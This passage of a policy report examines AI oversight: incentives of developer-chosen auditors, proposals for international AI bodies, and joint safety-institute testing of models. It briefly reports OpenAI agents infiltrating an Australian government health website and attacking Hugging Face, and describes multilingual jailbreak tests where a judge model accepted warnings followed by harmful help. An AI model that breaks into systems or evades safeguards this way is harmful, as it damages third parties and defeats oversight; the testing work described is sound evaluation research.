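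Trahan's changes would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The July text would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model in an emergency, but only after finding that catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier. The July text would also stop states from adding their own audit requirements, while Trahan's changes would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

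### Voluntary promises

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less demanding of developers than any compulsory audit law. President Trump signed it with OpenAI and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the safety work, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the process. The accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of later regulation, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for choosing a lenient one or ignoring a critical one.

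In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a separate promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. They could watch a model during training, see how staff use it before release, and look into an incident while the records are fresh.

However, access does not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses this problem. A company that invites evaluators normally decides who they are, which teams they may visit and what they may publish, and it can end the arrangement. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to accept minimum conditions, but they can decline.

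| Arrangement | Compulsory? | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who can remove the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, from approved verifiers | Usually the developer | The developer, subject to any contract; the state can withdraw approval |
| California AB 1405 | Only the auditor's registration | Usually the company, from registered auditors | Usually the company | The company, subject to any contract; the state can remove an auditor from the register |
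| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Apparently the developer, at least by hiring another auditor the next year |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Yes, for very large developers | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | No rule on dismissal by the developer; the government can revoke a licence |
| White House accord | No | The company | The company | The company |
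| Embedded evaluators | No | The company | Varies | The company |

### How choice can lower standards

A developer that chooses its own verifier can get an easy examination without bribing anyone. Suppose a failed assessment would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. A strict verifier would fail the developer's model 40% of the time, and a lenient one 10% of the time. The expected cost of delay is therefore $20 million with the strict verifier and $5 million with the lenient one. If the lenient verifier charges $5 million, its total expected cost is $10 million, so the strict verifier would be more expensive even if it charged nothing.

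Banning payment that depends on a verifier's findings, as California does, solves only part of the problem. The verifier gets this year's fee whatever it finds, but it also wants next year's contract. If it expects to keep a client for another five years at $5 million a year, an unwelcome finding puts $25 million at risk. If the developer can also try several verifiers and use whichever approval it gets, it needs only one lenient verifier to be approved.

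Competition between verifiers could reward a reputation for strictness if outsiders can tell strict firms from lenient ones. Customers and insurers may trust a strict firm's certificate more, which would give a developer with a safe model a reason to hire that firm. This is less likely to work for catastrophic risks, because strict and lenient verifiers may both have clean records for years, and the people harmed by a catastrophe may never have been the developer's customers.

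### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to correct these incentives comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, much as AI developers would under the Illinois law.

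The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, 240 factories continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

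Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

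This is unusually strong evidence because chance decided which factories had which system, but it does not show how much each change contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough alone.

Auditing AI also differs from auditing smoke. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, whereas only a handful of companies would count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. AI verifiers also specialise, and a team of chemists shouldn't test a model's ability to break into computers. A government could still draw at random from the teams qualified for each kind of test. AI verifiers hired by developers would have the same incentive to please their clients that Gujarat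 changed for its auditors.

### Credit ratings and competition

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and since the 1970s the borrowers themselves have mostly chosen and paid the agencies. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for many years, and many people expected more competition to improve it.

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). A third agency, Fitch, had grown quickly, but by different amounts in different industries. They used data on American corporate borrowers from 1995 to 2006 and found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch had a larger market share. The older agencies' ratings in those industries also became less closely matched to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

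However, Fitch was not assigned to industries at random, and it may have grown most in industries that already differed in other ways. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the question in 2015 and found no effect of Fitch's market share after accounting for differences between industries. The evidence from ratings is therefore much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. It gives reason to doubt that competition for clients will raise standards by itself, but it doesn't prove that competition always lowers them.

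### AIG and its supervisor

Public overseers can have the same problem if companies can choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could change supervisors by changing their legal form. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, was funded by fees from the institutions it oversaw, and more than a tenth of its income came from one of them, Washington Mutual. In March 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office from another federal supervisor. The move is a well-known example of forum shopping, which means choosing the authority most likely to give the answer one wants.

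The Office supervised the insurance company AIG because AIG owned a small savings bank. Another part of AIG had sold contracts promising to cover other firms' losses on huge amounts of debt, much of it linked to American mortgages. In September 2008, AIG could not pay what it owed under these contracts, and the Federal Reserve rescued it with an initial loan of $85 billion. The Office's acting director later told Congress that the Office should have acted earlier to stop AIG from selling the contracts. Congress abolished the Office in 2010.

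Countrywide is a better example than AIG of a company choosing its overseer. Other insurers opened savings banks for ordinary business reasons, so it is hard to show that AIG opened one to get a weak supervisor. AIG is more useful as an example of the danger of making a small agency responsible for a giant company whose riskiest business the agency barely understands. A small AI verifier might be in a similar position if it had to assess a developer with thousands of engineers.

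### One target for lobbyists or many weak ones

Capture means that an overseer has in practice come under the control of the companies it is supposed to control. This can happen without corruption, for example when officials rely on a company for information, share its view of what is reasonable or hope to work there one day.

If companies capture a single body, there may be no other overseer to object. Having several private verifiers avoids that danger, but each may be easier to influence. If three verifiers each had two developers of equal size as clients, a verifier that lost one would lose half its income. A public agency funded by parliament can displease a company without losing half its budget.

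American banking offers some evidence on whether smaller overseers are more lenient. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the banks cannot choose which one comes next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the states' greater concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources. It found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. An overseer can therefore be too lenient even when its staff have nothing to gain personally, and a ban on working for clients would not solve the whole problem.

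Companies can also influence the rules before any overseer exists. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, and a journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast expected less industry resistance to a federal bill modelled on laws the companies had helped to shape. Their involvement doesn't prove that the Illinois law is weak, and lawmakers need technical advice, but smaller companies have reason to worry. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed an industry standards body, the head of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

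California's answer is to require working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors will probably object to a rule that favours one of them, but they are less likely to object to a rule that is too easy for all of them. The safety experts would have to raise that objection.

Whether a company can punish an overseer for being strict matters more than how many overseers there are. Even a large public agency may be vulnerable to this pressure if ministers depend on the industry's goodwill. A small verifier may be safe if its clients don't control its income or its next contract.

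### Rules the evidence supports

The Gujarat trial most strongly supports taking control of both selection and payment away from the developer. A public body could keep a list of qualified verifiers and assign them by lottery within each speciality, after excluding any with a conflict of interest. Developers would still bear the cost through a levy paid into a common fund, which would pay every verifier a fixed fee. The fee has to be high enough to cover careful work, or verifiers will save money by checking less carefully.

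Repeat checks should also be routine. The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to order them but would not require any. A second team could re-examine a random sample of each verifier's work, and the verifier would not know in advance which parts would be chosen. Where nobody knows the right answer, the government could plant faults in a test model and count how many each verifier finds, which would be more informative than waiting for a disaster.

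The evidence on dismissal is less direct, but the reasoning is much the same. A verifier should have a fixed term, perhaps three years, and only the public body should be able to end it early. The developer could complain that the verifier was incompetent or had leaked its secrets, but someone outside the company would judge the complaint. Without this rule, a developer could accept a randomly chosen verifier and then replace it after the first unwelcome report.

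Verifiers assigned by lottery could still compete for the government's approval, which could answer an objection Clark and Hadfield might raise, that a lottery removes the competition meant to improve private regulators. The public body could give more work to verifiers that found the most planted faults or whose results were most often confirmed when others repeated their checks. Verifiers would then earn more by being accurate, as Gujarat's auditors did in the second year of the trial. The six signatories of the White House accord could try much of this without a new law, by pooling their auditors' fees and letting an outside body assign the auditors.

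## What a single body could do, and what it would need

An outside body that assigned auditors to AI companies would have one fairly narrow job. Plans from autumn 2026 would give a single organisation wider duties, such as writing safety standards for frontier models and convening governments when a model becomes dangerously capable. Its success would depend on its design and on whether the countries and companies that lead in AI accepted its authority.

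### The plans of autumn 2026

On 21 September, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the main government plan, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026), an essay that opposes the plan's central idea.

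The signatories want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold (a level of ability at which extra precautions apply). They do not say who could join, who would pay or whether the institution could inspect a company without its consent. The call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

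Støre has compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb would also like something similar within the UN. But he has not insisted on it, because some governments are wary of the UN, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

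Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not seem to have opened by early December. Nobody has announced how it would raise money or punish members that broke its rules.

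The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers and is funded mainly by their fees. FINRA is powerful because nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator. Stan reports that the companies initially wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the administration.

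Without a law behind it, the Standards Authority would lack both of FINRA's main strengths. A developer could refuse to join, or leave after a dispute, and keep selling its models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The Authority could still be useful if customers or insurers insisted on membership, but the least careful developers would have the most reason to stay out.

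In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible organisations in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One would assess the science, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would spread access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. They did not assume that one body should do all four jobs, and some of the jobs conflict. Spreading powerful models to more countries, for example, makes it harder to keep dangerous abilities under control.

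### Power, cost and speed

Cihon and colleagues compare centralised and fragmented institutions on six points, drawing mostly on the history of trade and environmental treaties. They wrote in 2020, before most AI safety organisations existed, so later events are a rough test of their reasoning.

Their first point, political power, favours a central body. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995, negotiators of environmental treaties began to avoid trade measures, such as import bans, for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no such central body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that climate negotiators wanted to cut. Governments took nearly three decades to agree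 on the Kigali Amendment, which phases hydrofluorocarbons down.

AI policy could produce a similar clash. One organisation might encourage developers to publish model weights so that poorer countries could use them, while another asked developers to keep the same weights secret. A powerful central body could settle the dispute, but if it focused mainly on catastrophes, it might also discourage labour or human rights organisations from acting on AI. The WTO's influence over environmental treaties likewise protected trade rules rather than the environment.

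A single country has limited influence over a foreign developer, and many countries acting through one body would have more. A recent incident in Australia strengthens this argument. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (Piper Alderman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government health website, and that the government complained that the company's disclosure was inadequate. A single body's influence would still depend on its strongest members. The WTO's appeals court, for example, stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

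Centralisation would also be more efficient. Hundreds of environmental agreements have produced "treaty congestion", in which countries pay repeatedly for travel, reports and secretariats. Poorer countries and charities suffer most because they cannot send people to every meeting. AI diplomacy has become similarly crowded. Between June and December 2026, a government following it had to track a G7 summit in Evian, the UN dialogue in Geneva, a Security Council meeting in New York, a gathering in Paris and a G20 meeting in Florida. If each forum took up half of one official's time, the five would need two and a half officials. That is a small number for Germany but perhaps a whole technology office for Moldova.

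Slow negotiation is a disadvantage of a central body. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26% under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38%. The larger number of parties was not the only reason for the delay, since the later round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Still, if an AI treaty took that long and was ready in December 2026, talks would have had to start in May 2019, a year before OpenAI introduced GPT-3.

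Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments. The UN's record supports this. Its members agreed in September 2024 to hold a global dialogue on AI governance, a forum with no power over anyone, and the first one took place 22 months later, in July 2026. National governments can move faster. Australia's prime minister signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, and seven weeks later his government announced plans for a law for frontier developers with its own regulator, but had not yet published a draft.

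According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objects to the September call because he expects a global agreement to take years. He argues that Europe and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions. His argument is a good reason to enforce the law now, but a weaker reason to drop the talks. Hacking laws mostly apply after a break-in and do not require anyone to test a model first. Prosecutors and diplomats can also work at the same time, although ministers have limited attention for both.

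Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution may be brittle, meaning slow to adapt and damaging when it fails. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. Companies would also have only one body to capture. If a flagship AI institution failed publicly, governments might become reluctant to try again, and one that survived but achieved little could block a better replacement. A fragmented system would fail completely only if all its organisations failed at once, but that is more likely when they share a fault, as Irregular's clients did.

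A new government can quickly change a safety body's purpose, as happened when the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025. The institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore could keep their own programmes. If the world had relied on the American institute alone, one election would have changed the whole testing agenda. The founders of a central body could guard against sudden political changes by giving its leaders long terms. They could also include a sunset clause, under which the body closes unless its members vote to renew it, to make it easier to get rid of a body that has stopped working.

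### Members, forums and coordination

A treaty can have many members or strict rules, but it rarely has both. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth versus depth. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change gave it few legal obligations so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left anyway. By contrast, the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate obtained voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Some people think these commitments helped because the countries would otherwise have done nothing, though voluntary promises are easy to drop.

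In AI, even weak commitments have not brought wide membership. The United States and Britain refused to sign a general statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the September 2026 call at its launch. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain and France joined this time, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The French group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

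These events strengthen the case for starting with a small group that has strict rules. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris text although their own government did not, so a group of countries may win commitments from important developers without Washington. The companies would probably find it harder to keep them if Washington objected. Google and Meta did sign the White House accord, whose six signatories promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). American developers seem more willing to make promises to their own government, at least when the promises are voluntary.

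Cihon and colleagues argue that forum shopping can help or harm. Rich countries used it to get their way on intellectual property over the objections of developing countries. They kept the issue away from a UN trade body, first by moving it to a specialised agency and then by taking it to the trade talks that created the WTO. Forum shopping also helped campaigners against landmines get a stricter rule. When talks on conventional weapons stalled, they moved to another forum and helped to produce the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which banned the mines outright.

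Countries now have many forums for AI cooperation. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. InfoCom reports that Støre considers the G7 and G20 more focused than the UN. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The choice of forum affects who takes part, since the G20 includes both the United States and China, while the G7 excludes China. The three developers responded to the failure of the executive order by planning a private body without federal oversight. A strict private body would be better than nothing, but politicians could use it as a reason to stop seeking something stronger.

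The history of policy coordination, the last of the six points, is mixed. The WTO has kept trade rules fairly consistent, but it grew out of many separate agreements that took decades to come together. Some scholars therefore think that many linked centres, an arrangement called polycentric governance, can coordinate themselves and try out more ideas. The 2026 declarations give this view mild support. The signatories of the September call want to build on existing mechanisms, while those in Paris named the International Network that links the safety institutes as a way to make test results comparable. But such promises are easy to make, and the new organisations' ability to coordinate has hardly been tested because they have made few binding rules that could contradict each other.

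The Paris signatories also declared, much as Oliver Ilott had, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But five of the nine governments that signed had backed the September call to explore a central institution.

### What nuclear inspectors may do

The International Atomic Energy Agency has operated since 1957 and has about 180 member states. Its inspectors mainly check that countries are not secretly using civilian nuclear material for weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every treaty member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and let the agency verify the declaration. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and they install seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so inspectors know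 roughly what quantity matters.

The IAEA has much less power over safety than over nuclear material. When a country breaks its promises about nuclear material, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. On safety, the agency publishes standards and sends experts to countries that invite them, but national regulators license reactors and shut them down. An "IAEA for AI" that could order the withdrawal of a dangerous model would therefore need a power that the IAEA does not have over reactors.

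The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection powers were too narrow at first. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited. They missed it because they normally saw only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. Investigators uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI inspectorate that could examine only the models developers chose to declare would have the same weakness.

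AI also has nothing quite like plutonium. Inspectors can't measure a model's danger by weight, and a person can copy a model onto a disk. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, since few factories can make them and a very large data centre is difficult to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, but the same chips can train a medical model or one that attacks computer networks, and a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train.

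The political conditions are also less favourable for an AI agency than for nuclear inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and inspectors can visit only the civilian sites those countries choose. Most inspections take place in countries that agreed not to build a bomb and received access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. An AI agency would need to begin with the United States and China, which lead in AI. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so either could block sanctions against itself. Countries such as Norway and Finland would have little to give up, because the leading models come from elsewhere.

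Rival countries can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the nuclear agency during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. On 20 September, American and Chinese leaders pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The two countries might first agree on a danger that threatens both, such as models that help terrorists make biological weapons. Agreeing to inspect each other's most valuable research would be much harder.

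### What the aviation agency may require

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets international standards for matters such as pilot licences and the airworthiness of aircraft. A country that cannot follow a standard has to tell ICAO how its rules differ. Since 1999 the agency has regularly audited how well national authorities supervise aviation. It does not license airlines and cannot ground aircraft.

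Other countries provide most of the pressure to meet ICAO's standards. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must recognise another's certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, but it can refuse those that fall short. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet the standards, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until September 2023. Mexico changed its aviation laws in the meantime.

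This is a more promising model for AI because it doesn't need a global inspectorate with power over the United States and China. A group of countries could agree on a standard and ban the sale of models that don't meet it within their borders. A developer that earned 30% of its revenue in those countries would usually meet the standard, even if its own government had never joined, unless doing so cost more than that revenue was worth.

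But a single AI safety body would lack some of aviation's advantages, such as agreed tests. Countries can also refuse to let an aircraft land, whereas anyone can download a model whose weights are public. And a sales ban wouldn't stop a developer from using a dangerous system only within its own company, as OpenAI was doing with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

| Body | Main functions | Members | Powers | Funding |
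|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution in the September 2026 call | Standards, verification, meetings of states | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Enforcement not announced | Not announced |
| FINRA | Rules and supervision for American brokers | Brokerage firms, mostly by legal requirement | Fines and expulsion | Mainly members' fees |
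| IAEA | Nuclear inspections, safety advice, promotion of peaceful uses | About 180 states | Inspects under agreements; reports violations | Mainly member states |
| ICAO | Civil aviation standards, audits of national authorities | 193 states | Publishes audit findings; members restrict flights | Mainly member states |

### An internet without a ruler

Konstantinos Komaitis thinks the September call is right about testing but is sceptical of the proposed institution. He would build expertise in many countries and connect it, as happened with the internet. No single organisation runs the whole internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries distribute the numerical addresses that identify connected devices, and ICANN coordinates domain names.

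Komaitis's AI network would consist of safety institutes and other evaluators that share standards for testing and security. They would need accreditation (formal recognition that they are competent to handle frontier systems) and controlled access to the models. Like the Atlantic Council, he argues that evaluators from a few countries miss problems elsewhere. He also wants governments to have their own evidence, because a country that depends entirely on developers for information cannot regulate them properly.

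He admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, with a few companies controlling much of the computing power, expertise and access to the best models. This weakens the comparison more than he allows. Internet operators had a strong reason to adopt common standards, since a network that ignored them could not exchange data with the others. If an AI developer ignores a safety standard, its model will work just as well and may reach the market sooner.

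Access is another difficulty. An engineer could study the internet's open standards and test them on her own equipment, but an institute in Nairobi cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. Institutes with no legal right of access can only make separate requests to the same few companies, and a developer could favour the least demanding institute and ignore the rest. The institutes would have a better chance if they negotiated together, but they would need somebody to conduct the negotiations.

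The internet's designers and governments distributed most of the work but centralised a job where everyone needed the same answer. Every domain name depends on one master list, the root zone, because two competing lists could send people who typed the same address to different websites. ICANN coordinates the list, and until 2016 it did so under a contract with the US government.

A central overseer is also more practical for AI than it would have been for the internet, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while the internet is made up of tens of thousands of separate networks. One body could probably watch those companies closely, but it could not understand how schools and hospitals in 190 countries use their models. Komaitis makes a good case for spreading the work of studying those uses across many bodies. A central body could negotiate access and decide who is competent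 to test, and institutes in many countries could do the testing.

### The price of merging agencies

A government that wanted a single national body could merge existing agencies instead of founding a new one. The United States did this after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress passed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002, and the new Department of Homeland Security combined all or part of 22 agencies, with about 180,000 employees. Most of the agencies joined in March 2003. Supporters hoped that one department would end the confusion among agencies responsible for borders, transport and emergencies.

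The department had to combine different pay systems, computers and accounts while its staff continued to protect the country. In January 2003, before most agencies had moved into it, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk government activities. Twenty years later, weaknesses in the department's financial and computer systems were still on that list. For many years, its morale ranked at or near the bottom among large federal agencies in staff surveys.

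When Congress merged agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, it did not consolidate its own committees that oversaw them. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks found in 2004 that the department's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. The merger also left out the FBI and the CIA, whose failure to share information had been one of the main problems before the attacks. A large reorganisation can therefore leave the most important coordination problem unsolved if the agencies involved stay separate.

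The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to disasters, had reported directly to the president before it joined the Department of Homeland Security. In the new department it lost some of its responsibilities and had to compete with counter-terrorism for money and attention. It then responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. FEMA's inexperienced leaders and serious mistakes by state and local officials also contributed, but Congress thought the structure was partly to blame. In 2006 it returned several functions to FEMA and restricted the department's power to take them away again.

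An AI agency would be tiny by comparison, so a merger should be much easier. It could still take up a lot of specialists' time, and there are few specialists. Suppose a government merged several teams with a total of 100 technical experts, and the reorganisation took up a fifth of their time for two years. The government would lose 40 person-years of expert work, and more if some of the experts left for better-paid jobs at AI companies. Several generations of models might appear before the new agency was working normally.

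Australia's plan avoids most of this disruption. Like the British business committee's plan, it would leave technical work to the existing institute and give enforcement to a new regulator, though Australia's regulator would have power only over frontier developers. The institute's testers could keep working while Parliament debated the law.

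## Shared tests, standards and scientific assessments

When several countries have their own testing institutes, two institutes may test the same model and get different results. Someone then has to work out whether the model or the method caused the difference. Governments try to avoid this by running tests together, agreeing on technical standards and commissioning joint reviews of the evidence.

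### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. The US became the first chair when the network met in November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped the network's old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

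The network cannot give orders to its members or to AI companies. Its members' funding is also unequal. By 2024 Britain had put over £100 million into its institute, while the American institute had $10 million for the year, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*.

National interests also affect the members' work. The US body takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Such interests may affect which measurements the members agree to work on, without necessarily distorting the measurements themselves.

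### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They wanted to compare their methods rather than learn something new about Llama, so they used public benchmarks that were already too easy for the best models. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the results.

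One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. If all three countries had required extra safeguards for models that scored above 92%, this model would have needed them in America and Britain but not in Singapore.

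The institutes exchanged code and records and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answer. A low limit can cut a model off before it has finished, and a crude program may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote "42 apples" instead of "42". After the institutes fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

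The gap was larger on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British team's. This time the gap came from different methods rather than a mistake. The American team let the model reason before answering and refined their instructions, while the other two teams gave it only basic ones. The American score is therefore a better guide to what the model can do when experts use it.

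The British and American institutes had each reported a margin of error of less than half a point. Those margins covered only chance variation within one institute's test. They did not include the effect of using another reasonable method, which would change the score by more than nine points.

### Ten languages and an automatic judge

The network next tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages, and presented the first results in Paris in February 2025. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into nine other languages, though they translated only part of the set into some of them (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

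Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages itself, which avoided most of the differences in settings that had caused trouble in 2024. But one mistake by Singapore could have affected every language, so Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computer systems.

A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people from the institutes read the answers in the languages they knew. The human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

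The automatic judge disagreed with the human reviewers about 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but no more than 5% in English. Most often, the model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute that relied on this judge alone would have overestimated the models' safety, and checking the judge only in English would not have shown the size of the problem.

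Human reviewers cannot settle every disagreement either. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violation in their country, because Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. The same answer can therefore help someone break the law in one country and be harmless in another, even if both institutes follow the same scoring guide carefully.

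The British led a separate set of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large. This time, before anyone ran a test, the members agreed on the instructions, the randomness of the model's answers, a limit of 100 messages and ten attempts at each task. This saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

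### Agents and faulty tasks

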